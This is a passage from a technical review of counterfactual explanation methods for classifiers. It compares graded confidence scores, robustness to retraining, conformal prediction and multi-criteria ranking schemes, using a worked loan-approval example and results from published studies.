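There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. Vardakas and colleagues cite it but compare their formula with DiCE and prototype-guided search instead. *ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) describes the graded scores but tests only the original BayCon. Its clusters come from DBSCAN, an older density-based algorithm that provides no membership probabilities. BayCon's validity averaged 0.54 across 30 datasets, ranging from 0 to 0.93. These results support the finding that BayCon often fails on clusters when it has only labels, but they can't show whether a graded score would have fixed the problem.

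The same study reports a roughly parallel result for DiCE, which uses a different search method. DiCE's validity never exceeded 0.54 when it worked directly with DBSCAN's labels. When it instead used probabilities from a classifier trained on those labels, its validity was 1.00 on 23 datasets and 0 on six, with no result for the last one. Matthews and colleagues describe this second version inconsistently, crediting it with perfect validity in one passage and grouping it with methods that mostly fail in another.

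*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026), which works on time series such as sensor readings, also trains a classifier on cluster labels and uses its probabilities to guide the search. It defines success by the classifier's prediction, so a candidate can count as a counterfactual even if the original clustering algorithm would have put it in a different cluster.

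## Which graded scores can be trusted

A classifier offers several graded scores that could replace BayCon's hard score, and they measure different things.

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | the model's estimate of how likely the target class is | may not match real frequencies, and is almost flat near 0 and 1 |
| Log-odds | the same estimate on an unlimited scale | can keep rising far from the data |
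| Distance to the boundary | how far an input must move before its label changes | hard to compute for complex models |
| Share of trees | agreement among the trees of one forest | changes in steps |
| Agreement among retrained models | how many versions of the model give the target label | someone has to train the versions |
| Bayesian mean and variance | the average probability over plausible model parameters, and its spread | depends on an approximation |
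| Conformal prediction set | which labels remain possible at a chosen error rate | its guarantee may not hold for inputs that a search selects |

### Probability, log-odds and distance

In the loan model, z is the log-odds of p, the predicted probability that the applicant will repay. Distance to the boundary is measured between inputs rather than on the model's output. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, define it as the distance from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

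All three rank the loan candidates in the same order because the loan model's boundary is flat, which makes the distance proportional to z. With housing fixed and the other features scaled by their ranges, the L2 distance is |z| / 9.64, or 0.004 for c1, 0.062 for c2 and 0.104 for c3.

A neural network's boundary bends, and its score rises steeply in some places and gently in others. An input with p = 0.95 can therefore be closer to the boundary than one with p = 0.80. Measuring the exact distance means finding the nearest input with a different label, which is as hard as finding the nearest counterfactual. The distance also depends on how closely the model fits its training data, so 0.1 can be large in one model and small in another. Veglianti and colleagues explain that an overfitted model's boundary twists around individual training examples, so the average input is closer to it.

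### When a probability misleads

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the applicants with a score of 0.80 repay. Suppose a bank's model is overconfident, with log-odds twice what they should be. Only 67% of the applicants with a score of 0.80 will then repay. This error doesn't change any labels, because a log-odds of zero stays at zero when doubled, so every counterfactual remains valid. But an applicant who asks what would give them an 80% chance of repaying will get the wrong answer.

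Calibration can also differ between groups. If the model overestimates repayment only for home owners, it may rank an owner above a renter who is more likely to repay. Applying the same correction to all scores cannot fix this ranking.

A score can also be high where the model has no training data. Suppose nobody in the training data earned more than 60. The loan model gives this applicant a probability of 0.51 at an income of 73 and 0.90 at an income of 100, but both figures only extend the trend from lower incomes. A calibration test can't detect this problem because it compares real applicants' scores with their actual outcomes, and none of them earned that much, so a separate measure of plausibility is needed.

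Near 0 and 1, the probability barely responds to changes in the input. For a renter with no income, a debt of 50 and no time in the job, raising income by 20 raises z from −9 to −7.4, but p only from 0.0001 to 0.0006. When z rises by the same amount across the boundary, from −0.8 to 0.8, p rises from 0.31 to 0.69. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, so any further increase in z leaves p unchanged.

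The log-odds don't flatten in this way, so they guide a search better when it starts from a confident refusal, but they don't make up for the lack of evidence at an income of 100.

### Steps in tree models

Suppose a forest has five trees, which vote to approve once income reaches 55, 62, 70, 78 and 90 respectively. The applicant with an income of 40 gets no votes, and would still get none at any income below 55. Incomes of 62 and 69 both get two votes, although 69 is 1 short of the 70 needed for approval and 62 is 8 short.

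More trees make the steps smaller. Some forests average the class proportions in the leaves instead of counting votes, which adds intermediate values, but the score is still constant between splits. BayCon's random samples can jump from one step to another, but BayCon can't use the score to tell which of two candidates on the same step is closer to approval.

The share of trees that vote for a class isn't necessarily a calibrated probability either. The trees learn from overlapping samples of the same data, so 95 out of 100 can agree because they all learned the same mistake.

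### Rescaling a score

Doubling the log-odds is a monotone rescaling, which means that a higher score always stays higher. It can't change a ranking that uses only the score. It can change a ranking by BayCon's product, as this table shows for the four best loan candidates:

| | p | p after doubling z | Product with p | Product after doubling z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.351 | 0.358 |
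| c2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.436 | 0.519 |
| c3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.313 | 0.378 |
| c4 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.325 | 0.305 |

After the doubling, c3 moves from last place to second, ahead of c1. The two versions of the model approve the same people but produce different explanations.

Weighted sums have the same problem. If the score is p minus five times the Gower distance, c1 scores higher than c3 with the original probabilities (0.10 against 0.02) but lower after the doubling (0.11 against 0.17).

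Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change a ranking by product, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change a ranking by sum. Most corrections for overconfidence adjust scores in other ways, so they can change these rankings. Anyone who uses a probability in a product or sum therefore needs to check its calibration first. This isn't necessary when comparing candidates only on the score itself.

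### Higher scores and retrained models

Counterfactuals with higher scores should be more dependable, because the model has to change more before their predicted class flips. This holds if a change to the model affects all counterfactuals equally, but retraining can affect some features more than others.

Suppose one option for the loan applicant is to raise income to 100 (p = 0.90), and another is to pay off the debt and stay in the job until year 20 (p = 0.77). The bank then retrains the model on data in which income matters less, which lowers the weight of income from 0.08 to 0.055. The new model refuses the first option (z = −0.3) but approves the second (z = 0.2), although the second originally scored lower.

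#### Confidence and local smoothness

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested how often retraining invalidates counterfactuals for neural networks. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network and found counterfactuals for it. Then they trained 100 more networks from different random starting weights, and another 100 with one training example removed.

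These minor changes invalidated many explanations. With different starting weights, 30% to 77% of counterfactuals failed for a method that minimises L2 distance. The highest failure rate for any method was 94%, on the Seizure data.

Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual's distance from x explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets. Earlier work on simpler models had suggested that counterfactuals further from x would last longer, but Black and colleagues argue that a network's boundary has many pieces, so moving away from one piece can bring a candidate closer to another.

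They argued that two other properties matter more: a high score, and a score that changes slowly around the candidate. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point with both. Several simplifications make the search fast, and the simplified version maximises the average score along a straight line from the all-zero input to the candidate.

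Applied to counterfactuals with a small L1 distance, the method cut the failure rate after retraining from new starting weights from 56% to 7% on German Credit and from 43% to zero on the Heloc credit data. It also moved the counterfactuals further from the original inputs, raising the average L2 distance from 1.33 to 3.40 on German Credit and from 0.24 to 1.71 on Heloc.

#### Looking at the neighbours

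In 2022, Dutta and colleagues listed three signs that a counterfactual for a tree-based model will last: the candidate has a high score, nearby points have high scores, and the scores around it vary little. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, combined the three for neural networks. They sample k points around the candidate and calculate

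stability = (1/k) × Σ ( f(xᵢ) − |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| )

A candidate's stability equals its own score minus twice the average amount by which its neighbours fall short of that score. Suppose one candidate scores 0.90 and three sampled neighbours score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. Its stability is about 0.89. Another candidate scores 0.95, so it would rank higher on probability alone, but its neighbours score 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95, which lowers its stability to 0.35.

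Hamman and colleagues used 1,000 sampled points per candidate and then trained 50 new networks from different starting weights. The table gives the average L1 distance from x and the share of counterfactuals that the new networks still accepted:

| Method | Heloc | German Credit | Cardiotocography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.40, 39% | 1.42, 59% | 0.21, 75% |
| Nearest counterfactual, moved until stable | 1.02, 98% | 4.81, 98% | 1.11, 100% |
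| Stable Neighbor Search | 1.20, 98% | 5.71, 98% | 3.34, 100% |
| Nearest real example | 1.91, 51% | 7.05, 95% | 0.39, 71% |
| Nearest real example that is stable | 2.50, 84% | 10.13, 100% | 2.22, 100% |

Moving the nearest counterfactual until its stability was high enough made it about as durable as those found by Stable Neighbor Search, and closer to the original input. Plausibility doesn't guarantee durability. On Heloc, the new networks rejected almost half of the nearest real examples, even though the original network had approved all of them.

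Hamman and colleagues also prove that a candidate that passes a stricter measure will probably remain valid after retraining, provided that retraining leaves the score at each input unchanged on average. The stricter measure replaces the observed differences between neighbours with the largest differences possible, given a limit on how fast the score can change.

This guarantee is difficult to use. With 20 features and the usual sampling width of 0.1, a sampled neighbour is about 0.44 away on average. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the strict measure can't exceed about 0.56, even for a candidate with a perfect score. If the score can change by up to 2, the measure can't exceed about 0.12. The results in the table come from the simpler formula, which has no guarantee.

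### Asking several versions of the model

A more direct approach is to train other versions of the model and measure the share that give the candidate the desired label. *Counterfactual Explanations With Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduced BetaRCE, a method that does this. The paper distinguishes this share from an ordinary predicted probability, which describes a single model's confidence. If every version gave the candidate a score of 0.60, for example, every version would approve it and the share would be 100%.

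With BetaRCE, the user chooses the kind of model change to prepare for, such as new starting weights, resampled data or a different network size, and the share of future models that should agree. The method trains 32 models with such changes and uses them to make a cautious estimate of the true share. It then moves an existing counterfactual until the estimate reaches the chosen share. The same 32 models are used for every applicant.

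The estimate has to be cautious because 32 models is a small sample. When all 32 agree, the lower bound on the true share is about 0.94 at the 95% confidence level, and it falls to about 0.88 if one disagrees. A user who asks for 0.90 therefore gets only candidates on which all 32 agree.

On the Heloc data, BetaRCE with a target of 0.90 raised the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid under new starting weights from 75% to 90%. The average L1 distance rose only from 2.78 to 2.91. With resampled training data, validity rose from 79% to 88%, slightly below the target, and the distance rose to 4.50.

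Counting votes from retrained models, as BetaRCE does, was not clearly better than examining one model closely. RobX, by Dutta and colleagues, uses only the original model's scores around a candidate. With its better setting, 96% of its counterfactuals on Heloc stayed valid under resampled data, at a distance of 3.94, which made them both more durable and closer than BetaRCE's. With a narrower sampling region, 81% stayed valid. Stępka and colleagues object that RobX depends on such tuning and on the original model being well calibrated. BetaRCE's target is easier to interpret, but it covers only the kinds of change that the user anticipated.

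#### Bayesian mean and variance

A Bayesian classifier treats the model's parameters as uncertain and averages predictions over many plausible values of those parameters. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, from February 2026, uses this approach in PSCE, a method for "probabilistically safe" counterfactuals. A candidate is safe if its average probability for the target class is at least 0.95 and the variance of that probability is at most 0.01.

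The variance matters because versions of the model can disagree even when their average is high. Suppose nine out of ten sampled versions of the loan model give a candidate a probability of 1.0 and the tenth gives it 0.5. The average is 0.95, but the variance is 0.0225, so the candidate fails. A candidate that gets 0.95 from every version has the same average but zero variance, so it passes.

PSCE comes with a theorem about retraining:

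new average probability ≥ old average probability − 2 × √(D / 2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the parameter distribution has changed. If the old average is 0.95, the new one must stay at or above 0.5 as long as D is at most 0.101. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Without it, the limit on D would be four times as high, at 0.405.

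Even the higher limit is strict for a neural network. When the approximation treats parameters as independent, as PSCE's does, D adds up over all of them. In a network with 1,000 parameters, moving every parameter's mean by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a D of 5. The published test of the theorem used breast cancer data, added 1% more training data at a time and updated only the network's final layer, with a very small learning rate. D never exceeded 0.0005, and the counterfactual's probability never moved by more than 0.0024. The bound held, but almost any counterfactual with a high score would survive such small updates.

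In a comparison with two other Bayesian methods on five datasets, PSCE had the best robustness score on all five with one way of approximating the parameter distribution, and on four with another. Its counterfactuals were also more plausible, but some failed to change the label in the first place. On the breast cancer data with a Bayesian neural network, 87% of PSCE's counterfactuals changed the label, compared with 85% and 78% for the other methods. The comparison kept every candidate, including those that didn't meet PSCE's safety thresholds, so the theorem doesn't cover all of them.

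### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The model is confident by this standard if the set contains only "approve", and the case is uncertain if the set contains both labels.

Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, build counterfactuals on this idea. In the loan example, their simplest version would work as follows:

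1. Set aside 99 past loans that the model has not trained on.
2. For each loan, record how strongly the model favoured the wrong label. This is −z if the borrower repaid and z if the borrower defaulted.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these numbers as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new candidate, include "approve" if −z is at most 0.9 and "refuse" if z is at most 0.9.
5. Return the nearest candidate whose set contains only "approve".

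Candidates c1 (z = 0.04) and c2 (z = 0.6) get both labels, while c3 (z = 1.0) gets only "approve". In this two-class example, the procedure only raises the approval threshold from z = 0 to z = 0.9, or from p = 0.50 to p = 0.71. It keeps every fault in how the scores rank candidates, including high confidence far from the data.

The 90% guarantee also applies to new cases that resemble the 99 past loans. A search picks a counterfactual for its score and distance, so it isn't a typical new applicant. Bilkhoo and colleagues show on a small synthetic dataset that this simple version can return a counterfactual in an area with no data.

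Their full method, CONFEX-Tree, calculates a separate cut-off for each small region of the inputs, using only past cases from that region. It rejects a candidate that is too far from those cases. An exact solver then finds the nearest candidate that passes. The table shows results for neural networks, with plausibility based on the Local Outlier Factor (higher is better):

| Method | California Housing: distance, plausibility | German Credit: distance, plausibility |
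|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.02, 0.38 | 1.69, 0.50 |
| One cut-off everywhere | 0.03, 0.36 | 1.83, 0.23 |
| Local cut-offs (CONFEX-Tree) | 0.21, 0.72 | 2.58, 1.00 |

Demanding more confidence with a single cut-off didn't improve plausibility. Local cut-offs did, but on California Housing they made the counterfactuals about ten times as far from the original as the nearest ones. With local cut-offs, the explanations' sensitivity to small changes in x fell from 41.8 for the nearest counterfactual to 0.26 on California Housing, but rose from 0.09 to 0.28 with a random forest on German Credit.

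Bilkhoo and colleagues chose the region size that gave CONFEX-Tree its best plausibility, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. Sensitivity here describes whether similar people get similar explanations. They didn't test a different kind of robustness, whether explanations remain valid after the model is retrained.

The 90% guarantee is hard to check, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would repay. So Bilkhoo and colleagues replaced each counterfactual with the nearest real test case that met the same condition. The single cut-off fell short of 90%, while local cut-offs with small regions reached it or came close. When they asked for 99% with very small regions, no test case qualified. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine past cases in a region and a 99% guarantee at least 99, so people in sparse regions may get no explanation.

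### Searching for a chosen confidence

In June 2026, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, proposed letting the user choose the confidence in advance. Their method, TRUST, solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to |f(x′) − τ| ≤ ε

where τ is the target probability and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.1 in their experiments.

The classifier is a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, in which simple logical rules vote for or against a class. The conditions in each rule are partly random, so the machine draws many versions of its rules and averages their predictions. Bayesian optimisation tries 300 candidates to reduce the distance and the gap to the target.

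They tested targets of 0.50 and 0.85 on ten inputs from each of four datasets, repeating each search ten times. Each cell below gives the L2 distance, the confidence and the robustness. Robustness is the share of 50 copies, each altered by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, that get the target class.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues' method | Growing Spheres | TRUST, target 0.50 | TRUST, target 0.85 |
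|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | 0.372, 0.561, 0.656 | 0.370, 0.524, 0.792 | 0.304, 0.452, 0.347 | 0.372, 0.805, 1.000 |
| Synthetic, 5 features | 0.367, 0.536, 0.508 | 0.289, 0.587, 0.934 | 0.375, 0.506, 0.523 | 0.372, 0.809, 1.000 |
| Iris | 0.471, 0.768, 0.970 | 0.396, 0.584, 0.824 | 0.366, 0.417, 0.216 | 0.507, 0.777, 0.925 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 0.346, 0.501, 0.750 | 0.320, 0.500, 0.674 | 0.277, 0.883, 1.000 | 0.099, 0.917, 1.000 |

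With the target of 0.85, robustness was perfect on three datasets and 0.925 on Iris. The table supports a weaker claim than Abeyrathna and colleagues' conclusion that higher-confidence counterfactuals are generally more robust.

#### Candidates that never crossed the boundary

With a target of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.1, TRUST accepts any confidence from 0.40 to 0.60, so it accepts candidates that do not flip the model's decision. The average confidence was 0.452 on the two-feature data and 0.417 on Iris, both below the decision threshold. Abeyrathna and colleagues nevertheless report that every query received a valid counterfactual.

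This explains much of the low robustness at that target. If a candidate hasn't reached the target class, most of its slightly altered copies won't either. It also makes the distances misleadingly short, since stopping before the boundary takes a smaller change than crossing it.

Minimising distance makes this worse, because it tends to select the near edge of the accepted range. If only income can change in the loan example, the exact solution for a target of 0.50 is an income of 67.4, where p is 0.40 and the model still refuses the loan. For a target of 0.85, the solution is 86.2, where p is 0.75. Requiring the probability to be at least τ would fix both cases.

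#### Different classifiers and light noise

Abeyrathna and colleagues ran the two older methods on a neural network and TRUST on the Tsetlin machine. The two classifiers have different boundaries, so a shorter distance for TRUST may only mean that the Tsetlin machine's boundary was closer to the ten inputs. The confidence values aren't directly comparable either. The researchers describe the Tsetlin machine's output as calibrated but report no test of its calibration.

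Comparing the older methods with each other is fairer, because they explained the same network. On the two-feature data, Growing Spheres had lower confidence than Wachter and colleagues' method (0.524 against 0.561) but higher robustness (0.792 against 0.656). Near the boundary, then, a slightly higher score did not predict which method's results would better withstand noise.

The noise is also light. In the loan model, about 66% of c1's altered copies would still be approved. Practically all of c2's would be too, even though c2 has a probability of only 0.65, so a perfect result in this test doesn't require a confidence of 0.85. The test also doesn't cover retraining, because TRUST's experiments never changed the model.

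#### The Haberman result

On the Haberman data, the counterfactuals were closer with a target confidence of 0.85 (average distance 0.099) than with a target of 0.50 (0.277). This could not happen if the search only required a minimum confidence and always found the closest valid candidate, because every candidate above 0.85 is also above 0.50. TRUST requires confidence close to the target, so a higher target could give closer counterfactuals if few inputs scored near 0.50. But the search for 0.50 returned an average confidence of 0.883, far outside its accepted range, and missed closer candidates with similar confidence. The result therefore reflects a poor search more than any benefit of a high target.

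One Haberman patient shows the expected pattern. The original record has nine positive lymph nodes. The counterfactual for a target of 0.50 has four, and the one for 0.85 has two, with age and year of operation unchanged. Both satisfy a rule that predicts survival for patients aged 73 or under with at most four positive nodes. But the rule has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening to at most three nodes, in which case only the counterfactual with two nodes satisfies it.

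#### Whether TRUST was first

Earlier tools already let users specify a desired confidence, although Abeyrathna and colleagues describe their objective as the first to make confidence a user-specified constraint. The 2023 software by Dandl and colleagues takes a range of desired probabilities, such as 60% or more in their German Credit example. Their version of WhatIf enforces the range strictly, because it searches only real records whose predicted probability lies inside it. Wachter and colleagues also used a penalty to push the prediction toward a chosen score.

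The newer part of TRUST uses rules to explain why one counterfactual is more secure than another. For the Haberman patient, a confidence score alone would show that two nodes are safer than four, while the rule shows that four is riskier because the threshold may move from four to three. These explanations require the classifier to be a Tsetlin machine, so they aren't available for an ordinary black box.

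## Combining the criteria into a ranking

A method that scores its candidates on several criteria must then rank them. The table below shows the main criteria for the five loan candidates. It includes two distances because they lead to different rankings.

| | Decision | Gower distance | L1 scaled by MAD | Features changed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | approve | 0.0825 | 6.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
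| c2 | approve | 0.10 | 8.00 | 1 | 0.65 |
| c3 | approve | 0.1425 | 6.28 | 2 | 0.73 |
| c4 | refuse | 0.0775 | 6.20 | 1 | 0.47 |
| c5 | refuse | 0.0125 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |

### Products and weighted sums

BayCon multiplies scores for the label (S_y), closeness to x (S_x) and unchanged features (S_f), so a candidate that scores 0 on any of them gets a product of 0. This is useful for the label, but S_f is 0 whenever all the features change. If the applicant's four features changed to an income of 61, a debt of 15, 3 years in the job and home ownership, the model would approve the loan (p = 0.52), but the product would be 0, the same as for a refusal.

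A weighted sum has no veto:

score = w_y × S_y + w_x × S_x + w_f × S_f

The weights add up to 1. A candidate can now make up for failing one criterion by doing well on the others. With equal weights and a hard score for the label, the approved application that changes all four features scores 0.553, which is lower than the scores of c4 (0.558) and c5 (0.579), both of which the model refuses.

A smaller weight on the label makes this worse. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the unchanged application beats c3 once w_y falls below 0.24, and beats c1 once it falls below 0.14. A weight above 0.5 prevents such results, because every success then gets more than 0.5 from the label alone and no failure can get that much from the other criteria combined.

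Sums and products also rank compromises differently. Suppose three counterfactuals have closeness and sparsity scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The product is highest for the middle one, at 0.16 against 0 for the others. A weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 never ranks the middle one first, because its score is always 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more.

### Filtering on the label first

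A simpler rule is to discard every candidate with the wrong label and sort the rest. Stefanowski notes that, beyond checking validity, there are no clear guidelines for using any single measure of counterfactuals. This is a good reason to treat the label differently from the other criteria.

Filtering removes c4 and c5. The order of the other three depends on the sorting rule:

| Sort by | Order |
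|---|---|
| Gower distance | c1, c2, c3 |
| L1 scaled by MAD | c3, c1, c2 |
| Features changed, then either distance | c1, c2, c3 |
| Predicted probability | c3, c2, c1 |

Candidate c3 can come first or last, although all four rules use the same model and the same three counterfactuals.

When a rule sorts by one criterion and then another, the second only breaks ties in the first. Two candidates rarely have exactly the same distance, so a rule that sorts by distance and then by the number of features changed almost never uses the feature count. Both criteria matter if the rule sorts by feature count first, because many candidates change the same number of features.

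### The Pareto front

The Pareto front, which keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates, avoids weights and priorities. Its contents still depend on which criteria someone includes:

| Criteria | Front |
|---|---|
| After filtering: Gower distance, features changed | c1 |
| After filtering: L1 scaled by MAD, features changed | c1, c3 |
| After filtering: Gower distance, features changed, probability | c1, c2, c3 |
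| No filter: hard score, Gower distance, features changed | c1, c5 |

When candidates are compared on Gower distance and the number of changed features, c1 dominates all the other approved whole-number applications, about 74,000 of them. Adding the predicted probability as a third criterion puts every whole-number income from 73 to 100 on the Pareto front, because each extra £1,000 increases the distance but also raises the probability. A graded score therefore gives the user at least 28 options instead of one, and someone still has to choose between them.

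The last row has the same weakness as MOC's unfiltered front: c5 stays on it because it is so close to x.

### Distance to an ideal point

The ideal point method picks one candidate from the front. It constructs an imaginary candidate with the best value found for each criterion and selects the real candidate closest to it. The criteria have different units, so the method first rescales each one, for example to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For the three loan counterfactuals, this gives:

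| | Gower distance | Features changed | Probability | L2 distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| c2 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| c3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The method selects c2, which comes first under none of the sorting rules above.

However, this choice depends on which other candidates are in the set. Suppose the search also returns an application with an income of 100, no debt, 20 years in the job and an owned home. Its probability is 0.998, but it changes every feature and is far from x. Including it stretches all three scales, which makes the scaled differences in distance between c1, c2 and c3 small. Candidate c3 is then closest to the ideal, at 0.65, and c2 is second, at 0.72, so adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the winner. Fixing the ideal values and the scales in advance prevents this.

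Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) combined all these steps in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*. They ran nine counterfactual methods, pooled the results, removed invalid and non-actionable candidates, found the Pareto front and selected the candidate closest to the ideal point. They used three criteria: distance from x, average distance to real neighbours, and the share of those neighbours with the same predicted label as the candidate.

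In their example from the Adult census data, the nine methods returned 82 candidates for one person. Five had the wrong label, and 18 changed race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, 13 were on the front. The selected explanation changed only capital gain, raising it from 0 to 17,327.

The method ranked first on all four datasets when results were averaged over seven quality measures. The comparison favours it somewhat, because those measures include the three criteria it uses for selection and actionability, which it enforces with a filter. The method also compromised between measures. On German Credit, the version using L1 distance to the ideal found counterfactuals for which 85% of neighbours had the same predicted label, against 44% for DiCE, but they were more than twice as far from the original input, at 3.83 against 1.69.

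Stępka and colleagues present the ideal point as a method that doesn't require users to state their preferences, but it has preferences built in. They acknowledge that, with rescaled criteria and L1 distance, choosing the closest candidate is the same as minimising an unweighted sum. The full range of each criterion therefore counts equally. To check how much this matters, they simulated users with 136 combinations of weights. On Adult, their method's choice was the best one for about 85% of the combinations, and it did worse mainly when one criterion had nearly all the weight. This is encouraging, but real users' weights may not be spread evenly over the possible combinations.

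A related method, TOPSIS, also uses the worst value for each criterion. It ranks candidates by

closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the distance to the ideal point and D⁻ the distance to the worst point. With the scaling in the table, c2 scores 0.74, c1 0.59 and c3 0.41, so the order is the same as before.

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) used TOPSIS to rank counterfactual explanations of what a rule-based smart home does, such as why a lamp is on. They first removed changes that the user can't control, such as the weather, then ranked the remaining counterfactuals on four criteria, including how few changes each one needs and how unusual those changes are. Their study of 17 people compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations, so it didn't test whether TOPSIS had selected the best counterfactual.

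### What the axioms require of a ranking

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* approaches ranking from the other direction. It states properties that an explainer should have and works out which rankings are compatible with them. An explanation here is a set of new feature values to put into x, such as "income 73". Three of the properties are:

- **Success:** the explainer returns at least one explanation for every input.
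- **Novelty:** an explanation contains no value that x already has.
- **Weak validity:** putting the new values into x changes the label.

The paper proves that an explainer has all three properties exactly when its explanations are at the top of some "faithful ranking". In a faithful ranking, every set of values that satisfies novelty and weak validity ranks strictly above every set that doesn't.

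This supports treating the label as a hard requirement. GeCo's rule does this by ranking every failure below every success. A product that includes a graded score isn't faithful if it ranks c4 above c3. The explainer could still have the three properties if its top candidate were always valid, but BayCon's regression results show that this isn't guaranteed.

The theorem doesn't restrict how valid explanations are ranked against each other. For any explainer with the three properties, a suitable ranking can put whatever the explainer returns at the top, all other valid explanations next and everything else at the bottom. So the theorem doesn't determine whether c1 is better than c3, or whether a higher predicted probability should count in the ranking.

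The paper shows that several existing approaches correspond to faithful rankings, and they give very different answers for the loan applicant:

| Rule for ordering the valid explanations | Whole-number applications in first place |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance (Gower) | 1: income 73 |
| Fewest changed features | 28: any income from 73 to 100 |
| No smaller subset of the changed features would be enough | 119: the same 28, plus 91 that change debt and job years |

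The last rule includes paying off the debt and staying in the job until year 8, because neither change alone can bring approval. The number of features doesn't matter under this rule, so a two-feature explanation can tie with a one-feature explanation.

Weak validity guarantees a changed label only while the applicant's other features stay the same. An income of 73 is enough with a debt of 20 but not with a debt of 50. The paper also defines strong validity, which requires the new values to change the label whatever the other features are. It proves that no explainer can combine strong validity with success and novelty for every model and input.

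### Wachter's loss as a probability distribution

Kinjo gives a different theoretical account, which applies to the loss that Wachter and colleagues introduced. Instead of looking only for the candidate with the lowest loss, it assigns a probability to every candidate:

P(x′) ∝ e^(−η × loss(x′) − d(x, x′))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η has the same role as λ in the earlier formulas. The factor e^(−d) acts as a prior, a starting distribution that favours candidates near x. The factor e^(−η × loss) lowers the probability of candidates that miss the target.

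The mode is the candidate with the highest probability. Since e^(−a) falls as a rises, it is also the candidate with the lowest η × loss + d, the objective that Wachter and colleagues minimise. Kinjo calls the distribution a Gibbs posterior. It comes from generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the usual likelihood with a loss.

#### With a hard score

Kinjo uses graded losses, namely squared error and cross-entropy, but the formula also works with a loss of 0 for the desired label and 1 for any other. It then becomes

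P(x′) ∝ e^(−d) if the candidate has the desired label

P(x′) ∝ e^(−η) × e^(−d) otherwise

Every failure's prior weight is multiplied by the same constant, so the model's output doesn't distinguish between failures. As with λ earlier, the mode is the nearest counterfactual if its distance is less than η, and the unchanged input otherwise.

Suppose only income can change, in whole numbers, and distance is the change divided by 100. The distribution then looks like this:

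| η | Probability that the model approves | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | income 40 (unchanged) |
| 1 | 44% | income 73 |
| 5 | 98% | income 73 |

At η = 1, the mode is a valid counterfactual, but most of the probability is still on refused applications, so a random draw will usually not be a counterfactual. As η grows, the probability of drawing a refused application goes to zero and the distribution approaches the prior restricted to counterfactuals.

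BayCon's product for classification is the special case where d is −log(S_x × S_f) and η is infinitely large. A counterfactual then has weight S_x × S_f, and a failure has weight 0. The choice between adding and multiplying scores is partly a choice of scale, because multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms.

#### With a graded score

With approval as the target, cross-entropy loss (−log p) turns the formula into

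P(x′) ∝ p^η × e^(−d)

At η = 1, this is the predicted probability times the prior weight. Candidate c4 now has a weight of 0.34 and c5 has 0.09, whereas with the hard score c4 had 0.27 and c5 had 0.35. But the mode also moves, from an income of 73 to about 97, because a higher probability still adds weight beyond the point of approval. The Bayesian version therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the scores it contains.

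It also doesn't show that any particular distance is correct. The user chooses the prior, and Kinjo writes that this prior doesn't represent how the data arise. The posterior helps the user choose among valid solutions and isn't evidence about an unknown fact.

#### Choosing something other than the mode

A distribution is useful in practice because it allows other ways of choosing. Kinjo compared the mode with the average of all sampled candidates and with a cautious rule that minimises the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes when small errors affect the input.

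In a regression test with two features, the average of the good candidates had a loss of 3.65, against 0.43 for the estimated mode, and none of its slightly altered copies reached the target. The good candidates lay along a curve, so their average fell beside it.

The cautious rule was more useful. In a test with ten features, 97.5% of its altered copies reached the target, compared with 54% for a direct search for the lowest objective. But the cautious rule moved the input more than twice as far (3.25 against 1.47). The estimated mode had a loss of 1.82 in the same test, compared with 0.02 for the direct search, because the peak of a ten-dimensional distribution is hard to find from a few thousand samples.

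### Computed measures and people's ratings

None of these rules can show whether the criteria are the ones people care about. Liedeker and colleagues tested this with 167 participants and 85 counterfactuals, which explained predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each participant saw 12 of the counterfactuals and rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

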